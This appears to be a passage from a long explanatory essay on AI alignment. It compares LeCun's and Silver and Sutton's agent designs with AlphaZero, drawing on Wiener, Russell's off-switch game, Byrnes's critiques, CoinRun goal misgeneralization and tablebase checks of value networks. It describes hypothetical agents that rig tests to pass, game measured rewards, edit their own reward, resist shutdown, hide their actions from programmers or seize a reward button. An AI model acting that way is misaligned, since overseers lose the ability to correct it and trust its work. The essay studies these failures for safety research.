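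At the upper level, training now has to change the reward function so that the walks no longer earn the highest reward. Halving the weight on steps would do this, and so would doubling the weight on heart rate. The user's complaint fits both changes equally well, but the first leads the agent to recommend running with rest days, and the second leads it to recommend hard sprints every day. If training happens to produce the second change, the user spends some weeks exhausted and short of sleep, then complains again, and the reward function changes again.

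With enough rounds, this process could well settle on something the user likes, but each round takes weeks and yields little user feedback. A watch that records heart rate every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while a user who rates the programme every Sunday gives one rating. Upper-level training therefore has to use a handful of ratings to learn how to value thousands of readings.

The two levels can catch different mistakes. If the agent forecasts that running will lower the heart rate by four beats and the watch shows a fall of one, the lower level has a measured error to learn from, much as AlphaZero learns from the gap between its forecast and the result of a game. The readings can't show whether steps, sleep and heart rate add up to what this user means by fitness. The user can judge that, but only from what they notice. If the running is slowly damaging a knee that doesn't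 hurt yet, the watch shows progress and the user reports being satisfied, so neither level receives a signal that something is wrong.

### Planning without an end

Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with a world model, as LeCun does. Their health assistant might choose between recommending a local gym and a health podcast. Its world model would predict how each suggestion would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next, and the agent would correct the model as real measurements came in. An overseer might find these predictions easier to read than the lists of numbers in LeCun's design, if the model expresses them as heart rates and hours of sleep.

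Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Unlike a chess game, that stream may have no end at which a rule gives the full result. The value function therefore has to learn from unfinished sequences, and the chapter lists better methods for this among the problems researchers need to revisit.

Long plans are also harder to judge from a single step. Silver and Sutton point out that a step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, and still contribute to a good result, as a sacrifice can in chess. If a fitness plan begins with a week of worse sleep, a supervisor has to decide whether the agent has found something clever or made a mistake, and the commentators on move 37 got that kind of decision wrong.

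### What Silver and Sutton claim for safety

Silver and Sutton's most important safety claim is that people can repair a bad reward function while the agent is running. They discuss a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. In their scheme, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward function long before that point. They compare this to the way people set targets for one another and revise them after noticing that someone is gaming the target or neglecting the long term. They add that, as with human targets, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

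Silver and Sutton want the reward function to keep changing, because nobody will get it right at the first attempt. LeCun takes nearly the opposite view and wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed. Which of them is right depends partly on whether mistakes are more likely in the hand-written cost terms or in the feedback. If engineers can write good cost terms but feedback is easy to corrupt, LeCun's approach is safer. If feedback is mostly uncorrupted and the hand-written terms are mostly wrong, a fixed cost makes the errors permanent.

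Correction by trial and error also needs errors that people can survive and notice in time. Errors in a fitness plan usually meet this condition. Those of an agent controlling a power grid are less likely to, because the first sign of human concern might come after a blackout. Silver and Sutton don't settle whose concern should count, either. A fitness agent that sends its user out running with loud music at five in the morning might please the user but disturb the neighbours.

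Silver and Sutton also expect an agent that learns continuously to cope better with change than a fixed system would. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or change its behaviour when it recognised that it was causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress. Recognising distress is probably easier than giving the agent a reason to relieve it, which has to come from the reward function. An agent with a poor reward function might learn to prevent people from showing distress. Steven Byrnes, in a reply to the chapter, argues that the alignment problem for such agents remains unsolved.

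Their remaining argument is that learning from physical experiments could naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, because an agent has to wait for the results. A clinical trial of a new drug can't finish overnight, however clever its designer is. This limit applies only where learning depends on the physical world. AlphaZero could learn chess in less than a day because its games were simulated.

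### The risks they concede

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. An agent that pursues a goal on its own for months gives people "fewer opportunities" to step in than a chatbot does, because a chatbot's user reads each answer before acting on it. They conclude that such agents would have to meet a high standard of trust.

Silver and Sutton also concede that these agents may be harder to interpret. Today's language models often reason in written English, so a person can at least read the reasoning. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find more efficient ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous numerical calculations. They also want agents to escape the errors in human reasoning. They write that an agent trained on human thought from a thousand years ago might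 have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

Silver and Sutton propose rewards measured in the environment, which are closer to the score in chess than a reward model's estimates are, but they expect the agent's planning to become harder to read. A supervisor would have better evidence of whether the agent's past plans had worked, but less chance of understanding the next one before the agent carries it out.

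### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue these ideas at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, and Kahn's later article, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. The new recruits include three of Silver's colleagues from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning.

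The company's backers have described its approach in general terms. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the investment firm Sequoia, says the company is building a "superlearner" that starts with no human data and learns from the consequences of its own actions. It names the era of experience as the company's guiding idea, but doesn't explain what the system's rewards will be or who will be able to change them. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026) says the firm "pushed hard on governance" before investing and found Silver's answers convincing, but doesn't report those answers. The British government's investment fund Sovereign AI (2026) is supporting the company with money and access to supercomputers, and its announcement covers the scientific aims but not rewards or safety.

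According to Sequoia, the agent is to learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation. A vacancy on the recruitment site Fast AI Jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, also suggests this. If Ineffable does most of its training in simulated worlds, its engineers will set the rewards, which in chess are set by the rules. During that training, the agent would have no users to correct its reward function, and it would not have to wait for physical experiments.

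## The case that a learned value function will not match the objective

LeCun relies on engineers to write a good cost function, and Silver and Sutton rely on users to correct a bad reward function as problems appear. Their critics doubt that either method will give an agent the objective people intend. They also consider AlphaZero's record a poor guide, because the rules of its games defined its objective. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

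### Wiener's game-playing machines

Wiener started from programs that played checkers. The simplest ones scored each possible move with fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program periodically reviewed its past games and chose the weights that best matched the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its weighted score was an early value function, fitted, like AlphaZero's, to results that the rules defined.

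Wiener then imagined using such a machine to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. The machine couldn't learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Engineers would have to train it on a war game instead. The learning method would be the same as in checkers, but somebody would have to invent the rules for victory by guessing what the country really wanted. If the guess was wrong, Wiener warned, the machine might find a policy that would "win a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

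Wiener also worried about oversight. As machines learn, he wrote, their designers lose an effective understanding of how they reach their conclusions. Being able to switch a machine off is not enough then, because people may not know when to do it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

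Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". The board-game analogy offers a way to avoid that situation, because an overseer who can read the machine's plan before it acts can interrupt in time. It therefore matters how often the purpose is wrong, and whether an overseer reading the plan would notice.

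Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes up Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). A chess program's designers know its objective because the rules state it. Nobody can state completely and correctly what people want from a machine that acts in the world. A machine that pursues whatever its designers wrote down will therefore pursue the wrong thing to some extent, and the problem gets worse as the machine becomes more capable.

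### From the objective to the reward function

Steven Byrnes studies agents that learn by reinforcement and plan with a world model, the kind that both LeCun and Silver want to build. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), part of an online series, he describes two gaps between what designers want and what such an agent pursues. The gap between the objective and the reward function leads to specification gaming, and the gap between the reward function and the learned value function leads to goal misgeneralization. He excludes today's large language models from the argument because he thinks they still get most of their abilities from imitating human text.

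The first gap can appear even in a board game. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes retells the story of a graduate student who evolved programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, which gave it a win by default. The student wanted a program that was good at tic-tac-toe, but the code rewarded any win. A programmer can patch this easily because everyone knows what a proper win looks like. The reward for an agent that writes software is harder to patch. If the agent is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, it can replace them with tests that always pass, and there are many subtler ways to write bad code that passes.

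Byrnes sees no principled difference between a clever solution and a loophole when the designers anticipated neither. Move 37 and the crashed opponent both came from a search for whatever would win, so designers who want a system to find unexpected solutions should also expect it to find some loopholes.

Byrnes agrees with the common reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent will understand what its designers meant, but he doesn't think this helps. The understanding is in the agent's world model, which might accurately predict that the designers will be horrified. That prediction affects the choice of plan only if the score depends on how the designers feel. Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant us to eat our children. We would understand what they meant but still refuse a gene that corrected their mistake.

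### From the reward function to the value function

People write the reward function, or at least decide what it will measure, but training produces the value function. A planner relies mostly on the value function because a reward function scores things that have happened, such as a blood pressure reading or a finished game, and a plan hasn't happened yet. AlphaZero's search, for example, has to use the value network to evaluate every position before the end of the game.

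Training moves the value function towards the rewards the agent receives, so the two should roughly agree in familiar situations. But an agent that invents new plans will often be in unfamiliar situations, where the value function has to extrapolate. If AlphaZero misjudges a strange position, it loses a practice game and training corrects the estimate. Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that for some plans, such as copying the agent to other computers or editing the reward function itself, the correction would come too late.

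His clearest illustration is how people respond to addictive drugs. He treats the brain's innate drives as a reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Taking a highly addictive drug would produce a large reward, but many people avoid such drugs because they have learned to think of addiction as terrible. The reward function doesn't counteract this judgment, because it responds only once the drug is in the body. Some people go further and change the reward itself. A person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect.

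A programmer who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to pursue it would see the agent avoid the reward and then disable the part of the system meant to correct it. Most of us would call this behavior sensible, but we are looking at it from the agent's side.

The reward record may also fit more than one value function. Suppose the supervisor of the complaints agent deducts a point for every false statement she finds in a draft, and happens to find all of them during training. A value function that predicts a deduction for any false statement fits this record exactly, and so does one that predicts a deduction only for false statements she will find. If the agent then considers promising a delivery date that it knows is wrong and that she cannot check, only the first function predicts a deduction, and the training record does not show which function the agent has.

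LeCun's design partly avoids this second gap, because his planner uses the learned critic only to evaluate what happens after the plan ends. Within the plan, errors can still come from the world model or a badly written cost, but not from a mislearned value function.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of the second gap used small networks playing a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The program constantly generated new levels, so the agent couldn't memorise them, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

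Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers distinguish this failure, in which the agent's skills carry over to new levels but its goal does not, from failures of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

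The reward function in this experiment gave reward only for getting the coin, as intended. To see what the value function had learned, the researchers measured its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

In another test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The value function gave its highest scores just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been, so an agent that followed those scores would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The reward was for reaching the coin, the value function gave its highest scores near the wall, and the policy network moved the agent right, although all three had led to the same behavior during training.

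This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise an agent by reading its scores. In the training levels, a supervisor would have seen the scores rise as the agent approached the coin, and would have had good reason to think the agent valued coins.

### What later work found

Several groups have since repeated or extended the experiment. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more often than a simple program that just moved and jumped to the right, which ran into the coin in 55.50%. The researchers also saw their agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

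More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels, and the agents became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. Both changes were easy to make, but the researchers already knew which feature had misled the agent.

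*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more general fix and a theoretical explanation of why it should work. Ordinary training maximises average reward. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs to the wall loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. The proposed method instead minimises the agent's largest regret, the gap between what it earned in a level and the best it could have earned, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. An automatic adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and keeps presenting them until the agent learns the intended goal. The paper proves that this method is robust where ordinary training is not. However, the adversary needs a correct reward function to measure regret and must be able to construct the revealing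 situations, and both are easier in a maze than in a customer's life.

Other recent work suggests that the goals an agent learns are at least partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Twelve had one goal, and the others learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs in all, many of them with colors or shapes that the agent had never pursued. Training had not specified which object to choose, but in about 90% of the held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

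Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training even when the second stage didn't reward them, and reversing the order could change their final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. The evidence so far comes from mazes eight squares wide, but if such predictions worked for larger systems, designers could anticipate a wrong goal before an agent acted on it.

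### Byrnes's objections to LeCun

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) is Byrnes's reply to LeCun's proposal for an agent with separate modules and a hand-written intrinsic cost. Byrnes thinks this design could lead to controllable agents, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost.

He objects to the self-protective terms, such as those for hunger and pain, because they give an agent reasons to resist control. A robot that is penalized when its battery runs low, and that can plan far enough ahead, has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Removing those terms wouldn't be enough, because almost any long-range goal provides a similar reason. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence: agents with very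 different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful, including staying switched on and acquiring resources.

LeCun doesn't explain how to write the social terms of the intrinsic cost, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, paid workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate frames from 1 to 10 for how joyful the people nearby look, whether someone is praising the robot, and so on. Engineers train a network on these ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. If the robot then strapped people into beds and kept them on morphine and heroin until they deliriously thanked it, the network might give the scene the top scores for joy and praise and the lowest for pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to think a robot wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

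To prevent this, the frozen network has to correctly rate scenes unlike any the workers saw, and the critic has to correctly predict how it will rate scenes that no one has seen. A planner makes both problems worse because it looks for the plan with the lowest cost, and so favours plans that either network wrongly rates as good.

One reader of the essay pointed out that the cost module in LeCun's design works on the world model's summary of the scene, not on raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network more reliable, but people would then have to label internal states that are hard to read and that change as the world model learns. Another reader proposed updating the world model very slowly, perhaps with no large changes over any five-year period, so that people and their interpretability tools could keep up. This would make the predicted states easier to decode, but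 it would give up much of what LeCun wants from a machine that learns by watching the world.

Vendrov's check seems a stronger reply to the drug example, since an overseer who decoded the predicted states would see the sedated prisoners. The check is less useful against a plan that looks ordinary but scores well for a bad reason, as running to the end of the level did in CoinRun. Byrnes allows that if people could interpret the critic well enough, they could compare it directly with the designers' intentions, and the hand-written cost would no longer need to be perfect.

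### Byrnes's objections to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any reward that Silver and Sutton might build from measurements, and imagining the result. An agent that ruthlessly maximised the steps on a fitness watch could attach the watch to a paint shaker. One that maximised recorded sleep could drug the user, and one that maximised a score on a Spanish exam five years away could bribe the examiner.

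Silver and Sutton answer that the user's feedback will change the reward function. Byrnes replies that this helps only if the system can reach a good reward function. He imagines a system that adjusts the weights on a hundred measurements, and he calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because he expects every setting to be dangerous if a powerful agent maximises it. In the fitness example, wherever steps have a positive weight, the paint shaker scores higher than any amount of walking.

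The user would notice the paint shaker and complain. Byrnes accepts that the cycle of training an agent, seeing it misbehave, switching it off and changing the reward works well today, but he expects it to fail when an agent can plan around it. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to interfere with its goal will prepare, possibly by hiding what it is doing.

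One reader gave probably the best reply on Silver and Sutton's behalf. Reinforcement learning had its greatest successes in games like Go, where cheating was practically impossible. Agents that do research or write software will have many opportunities to cheat, and if they take them, they will produce convincing papers and programs that don't work. Developers would then have to solve specification gaming before they could make agents more capable, so they would have the solution before the agents became dangerous.

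Byrnes answered that the user could simply have a reward button and press it only when sure that the work is good, for instance after the agent has earned a billion dollars and the money has been in the bank for a while. This could make an agent very useful without making it care about the user, and it would work until the agent was able to seize the button. The reader objected that so much human checking would lose most of the value of automation. They ended up disagreeing about how much easier it is to check work than to do it, which also affects whether a supervisor can benefit from reading an agent's plan.

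Another possible reply is to reward only short-term results. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little to gain from disabling its user. But it would also have no reason to start its user on a fitness programme that takes eight weeks to work, and long plans are much of what Silver and Sutton want from agents that learn from experience. Byrnes agrees with them that powerful agents will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

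Byrnes's argument is much more convincing about powerful agents than about the ones most people would use first. A fitness agent that can only send messages to a phone can't drug anybody or get a paint shaker. Nobody knows how capable an agent has to be before its users can no longer correct it, and Byrnes doesn't offer an estimate.

### Russell's remedy

If designers can't write down the right objective, they could build a machine that doesn't assume its objective is right. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behavior. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because their decision to stop it is evidence about what they want. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley formalized this argument in a small mathematical model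 called the off-switch game.

Suppose the complaints agent has drafted a frank public apology. It believes the apology has a 0.6 probability of settling the dispute, worth +10 to the company, and a 0.4 probability of exposing the company to a lawsuit, worth −20. The agent can publish the apology, drop it, or show it to a manager who knows which outcome would follow and will approve it only if it is good for the company.

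- Publishing is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Dropping the idea is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the manager stops the apology whenever it would do harm.

The general rule behind this is short. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, which the agent doesn't know. Acting at once is worth the average of $U$, and a well-informed person replaces every negative value with zero:

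$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Asking is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The agent defers because it is uncertain and the manager knows something it doesn't, so no one has to program it to obey.

### What the off-switch result assumes

The manager in this example never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong decision with probability $q$ in either case. Asking is worth 6 − 14$q$, which is better than dropping the idea as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the agent is more confident in its own judgment, asking stops being its best option at a much lower error rate.

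| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a manager who is never wrong | Error rate at which asking stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

As the agent learns more, it becomes more confident and has less reason to consult a fallible person. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. If it isn't, the agent will stop listening to people when it should be consulting them.

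The loss from asking also has to be small. At a probability of 0.9, asking is worth only 2 more than acting, so any delay that lowers the value by more than 2 removes the reason to wait. Wiener had the same worry about machines that work much faster than the people in charge of them.

The agent's uncertainty protects people from a bad outcome only if the agent has considered that outcome. If it gives the lawsuit a probability of zero, publishing and asking both appear to be worth 10, and even the smallest delay from asking makes publishing look better.

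The calculation also assumes that the agent's payoff is the company's payoff. If training has instead produced a value function that predicts the manager's approval, asking still looks attractive to the agent, but so does writing a misleading summary that will get the draft approved. This is another example of Byrnes's second gap. An agent can benefit from uncertainty about what people want only if it is trying to estimate what they want.

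Byrnes makes a related criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider framework behind Russell's proposal, in which a machine learns a person's goals by observing and interacting with them. He calls it a "desideratum", not a reward function. It describes how an ideal agent would behave, but someone still has to write code connecting a particular person, as represented somewhere in a learned world model, to the quantity the agent maximizes. Even if that connection is sound, there are limits to what a machine can infer from human behavior.

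Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar to Russell's idea on a very small scale in CoinRun. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, let an agent look at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, then produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person chose between the candidates after seeing one picture for each, the agent got it in 71.70%. These are a company's results for its own method, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. A single human choice was enough to pick the right goal because there were only two candidates and one of them was right.

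## Can a value estimate be checked against the truth?

The CoinRun researchers could show that their agent's value function was wrong because they had written the reward function and knew that the coin was the goal. The supervisor of the complaints agent needs a similar standard to judge a score of 0.81. A chess or Go program's estimate can be checked against the results of finished games, a deeper search from the same position and, in some endgames, a proven answer.

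### Finished games

A value network forecasts results, so the simplest test is to compare its forecasts with how the games end. One game proves little, since a player with a 70% chance of winning loses fairly often. Over many games, players given a 70% chance should win about 70% of the time. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence.

A network could be calibrated without being much use, for example by giving every position the average result. The Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts, also rewards a forecaster for telling likely wins from unlikely ones. If $p_i$ is the forecast for game $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the score over $N$ games is

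$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 gets 0.25. Suppose three networks evaluate the same twenty Go positions, and the player to move goes on to win from fourteen of them.

| Network | Forecasts | Wins | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 for all twenty | 14 of 20 | yes | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 for ten, 0.5 for the other ten | 9 of 10, 5 of 10 | yes | 0.17 |
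| C | 0.9 for all twenty | 14 of 20 | no | 0.25 |

Network B does best because it identifies which positions are nearly won. Network C is so overconfident that it does no better than a constant forecast of 0.5.

AlphaZero's training already includes this test, because each self-play game that trains the value network also checks its estimate against the result. The loss term $(z - v)^2$, where $z$ is the result and $v$ is the estimate, is four times the usual Brier score because it uses a scale from −1 to +1 instead of 0 to 1.

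The test covers only the kind of play that produced the games. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) measured White's average score in chess games AlphaZero played against itself, counting a draw as half a win. White scored 54.1% at the end of training, 51.8% with one second per move, and 50.8% with one minute per move. A forecast of 54.1% for the opening position would be right for the games at the end of training but too high for the slower ones.

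### A deeper search

A supervisor who can't wait for the game to end can give the program more time on the same position and see whether the score changes. Search makes play much stronger, so the later score is usually better.

Some errors show up even without extra search. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. The forecast shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move or when the board is mirrored. It also shouldn't change when a board without pawns is rotated, because pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction. If two forecasts that should match differ, at least one is wrong, but both could still be wrong if they agree.

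Agreement with a deeper search is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the deeper search uses the same two networks. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate, and gave its best move a 5.9% chance of winning. It spent 92.5% of the search on one unhelpful move and 7.4% on a more promising check, partly because its policy network rated the first move higher. The checkmate also required a sacrifice whose benefit appeared only at the end of the line. A supervisor who checked the estimate against this search would have become more confident in a wrong answer. Researchers have also built opponents that beat strong Go programs by steering them into positions they evaluate incorrectly.

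### Endgame tablebases

A tablebase gives the result of every position with a certain set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Programs build it by working backwards from the final positions, so its entries are proven rather than estimated. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess, revoof announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished a free tablebase for seven pieces, including the kings.

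Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every distinct legal position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, except those where no move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. The table gives the results for their stronger network, first when it played the move its policy network ranked highest and then with 400 simulations of search.

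| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
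| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

The other two endgames, a lone king against a queen or a rook, produced no mistakes. Over all nine, the network made mistakes in about 0.23% of positions without search and about 0.003%, or one in 29,000, with it. An early network, only 60 updates from random play, made mistakes in about 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it.

The rarer kinds of position generally had higher error rates, which these averages don't show. For example, only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, but the strong network on its own made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins. An overseer who tested a random sample of positions might miss this, but a tablebase lets the tester check every position.

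The study also shows that a search can need many simulations to overcome a wrong score. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. On a scale from −1 to +1, the value network scored the drawing move at 0.91 and the higher-scored of the two winning moves at 0.85. Leela kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations, fifteen times as many as AlphaZero used in training.

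Haque and colleagues counted wrong moves and left the accuracy of the value network for later work. Good play is not enough to show that the value estimates are right. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes a test of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to compare the value estimate for every legal position with the true result. The program played optimally, but its value network made many large errors, mostly in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In one position, the policy network picked a winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

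The value network predicts the results of self-play rather than perfect play, so its estimate can differ from a tablebase result without being a forecasting error. But the score of 0.91 for a drawn position with four pieces on the board was probably an error, since a strong program should rarely lose such a position.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to some five-piece endgames and to Stockfish, which by then also used a neural network. With both programs set to an Elo rating of 2850 and playing without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of the won positions and 1.07% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. When Stockfish had a queen and rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed but only 57.5% of those Stockfish played correctly. A chess player could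 investigate such a specific weakness.

Tablebases can also identify human mistakes without an expert deciding which moves were bad. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applies the same definition of a mistake to moves from recorded games, and finds errors even by the best players in the world.

This method can't be applied to most of chess. The game starts with 32 pieces, and in a University of Alberta (2024) talk, the same research group said that no human or computer knows what perfect play is in openings and middle games. In those positions, a score can be tested only against finished games and deeper searches. But the rules still determine a correct value for each position.

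### What happens when the rules change

Tomašev and colleagues showed how closely AlphaZero's target follows the rules. They trained the program from scratch on nine variants of chess, with the same settings each time. One variant banned castling, and another let players capture their own pieces. A third counted stalemate, where a player who isn't in check has no legal move, as a win for the player who forced it rather than a draw.

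The researchers then fitted a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the difference in the two sides' pieces. Its weights, measured in pawns, show how much each piece was worth to AlphaZero in its own games.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
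| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

A rook is worth more than five pawns in classical chess but only three when pawns can move sideways, because the extra mobility makes pawns more valuable. The researchers had no independent opponents to measure each program's strength, so they also asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, to study the games.

AlphaZero also applied the new rules literally. In the version where stalemate counted as a win, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because the program often chose it when checkmate was also available. In the version with self-capture, it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in games it was already winning. A human player would find this odd, but the reward was the same for a slow win as for a quick one.

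For each version, programmers changed a few lines of code, and the new rules determined the result of every later self-play game. The checks also depend on the code. If someone had accidentally made stalemate a win, the value network could still have been calibrated, agreed with deeper searches and matched a tablebase computed from the same code. Only a person who knew the real rules would have spotted the mistake.

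### Predictions and judgments of worth

The score an open-world agent gives a plan combines two things. One is a prediction of what the plan will lead to, and the other is a judgment of how good each outcome would be:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan})\; U(o)$$

$P(o \mid \text{plan})$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent carries out the plan, and $U(o)$ is how much that outcome is worth. In chess, the rules fix $U$ at +1, 0 or −1, so any error in the value estimate must come from $P$, but outside a game $U$ can be wrong too.

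Suppose the complaints agent predicts that a customer will stay with probability 0.8 after a $40 refund and 0.6 after an apology that costs nothing. If keeping the customer is worth $100, the refund scores 80 − 40 = 40 and the apology scores 60. If it is worth $300, the refund scores 200 and the apology 180. With the same predictions, the refund becomes the better choice once keeping the customer is worth more than $200.

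The company can check the two probabilities by waiting to see who stays and then calculating a Brier score. Checking is harder than in chess, because AlphaZero can play out both moves from one position but the agent can't send the same customer both letters. The company would have to choose some letters at random to learn what the alternatives would have led to.

Part of the $100 or $300 is also a prediction of how much the customer will spend. The rest might reflect how much the company should care about treating people fairly, or whether customers who are too polite to complain should get refunds too. No event next year will show that fairness was worth $150 rather than $50. If the agent reports only a total of 0.81, the supervisor can't tell which part she could check. A reward model doesn't remove the difficulty, because testing whether it predicts the graders' opinions doesn't tell her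 whether the graders were right.

### Rewards that explain the same behavior

A machine might be able to work out what outcomes are worth to people by watching what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from behavior and looks for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given behavior optimal.

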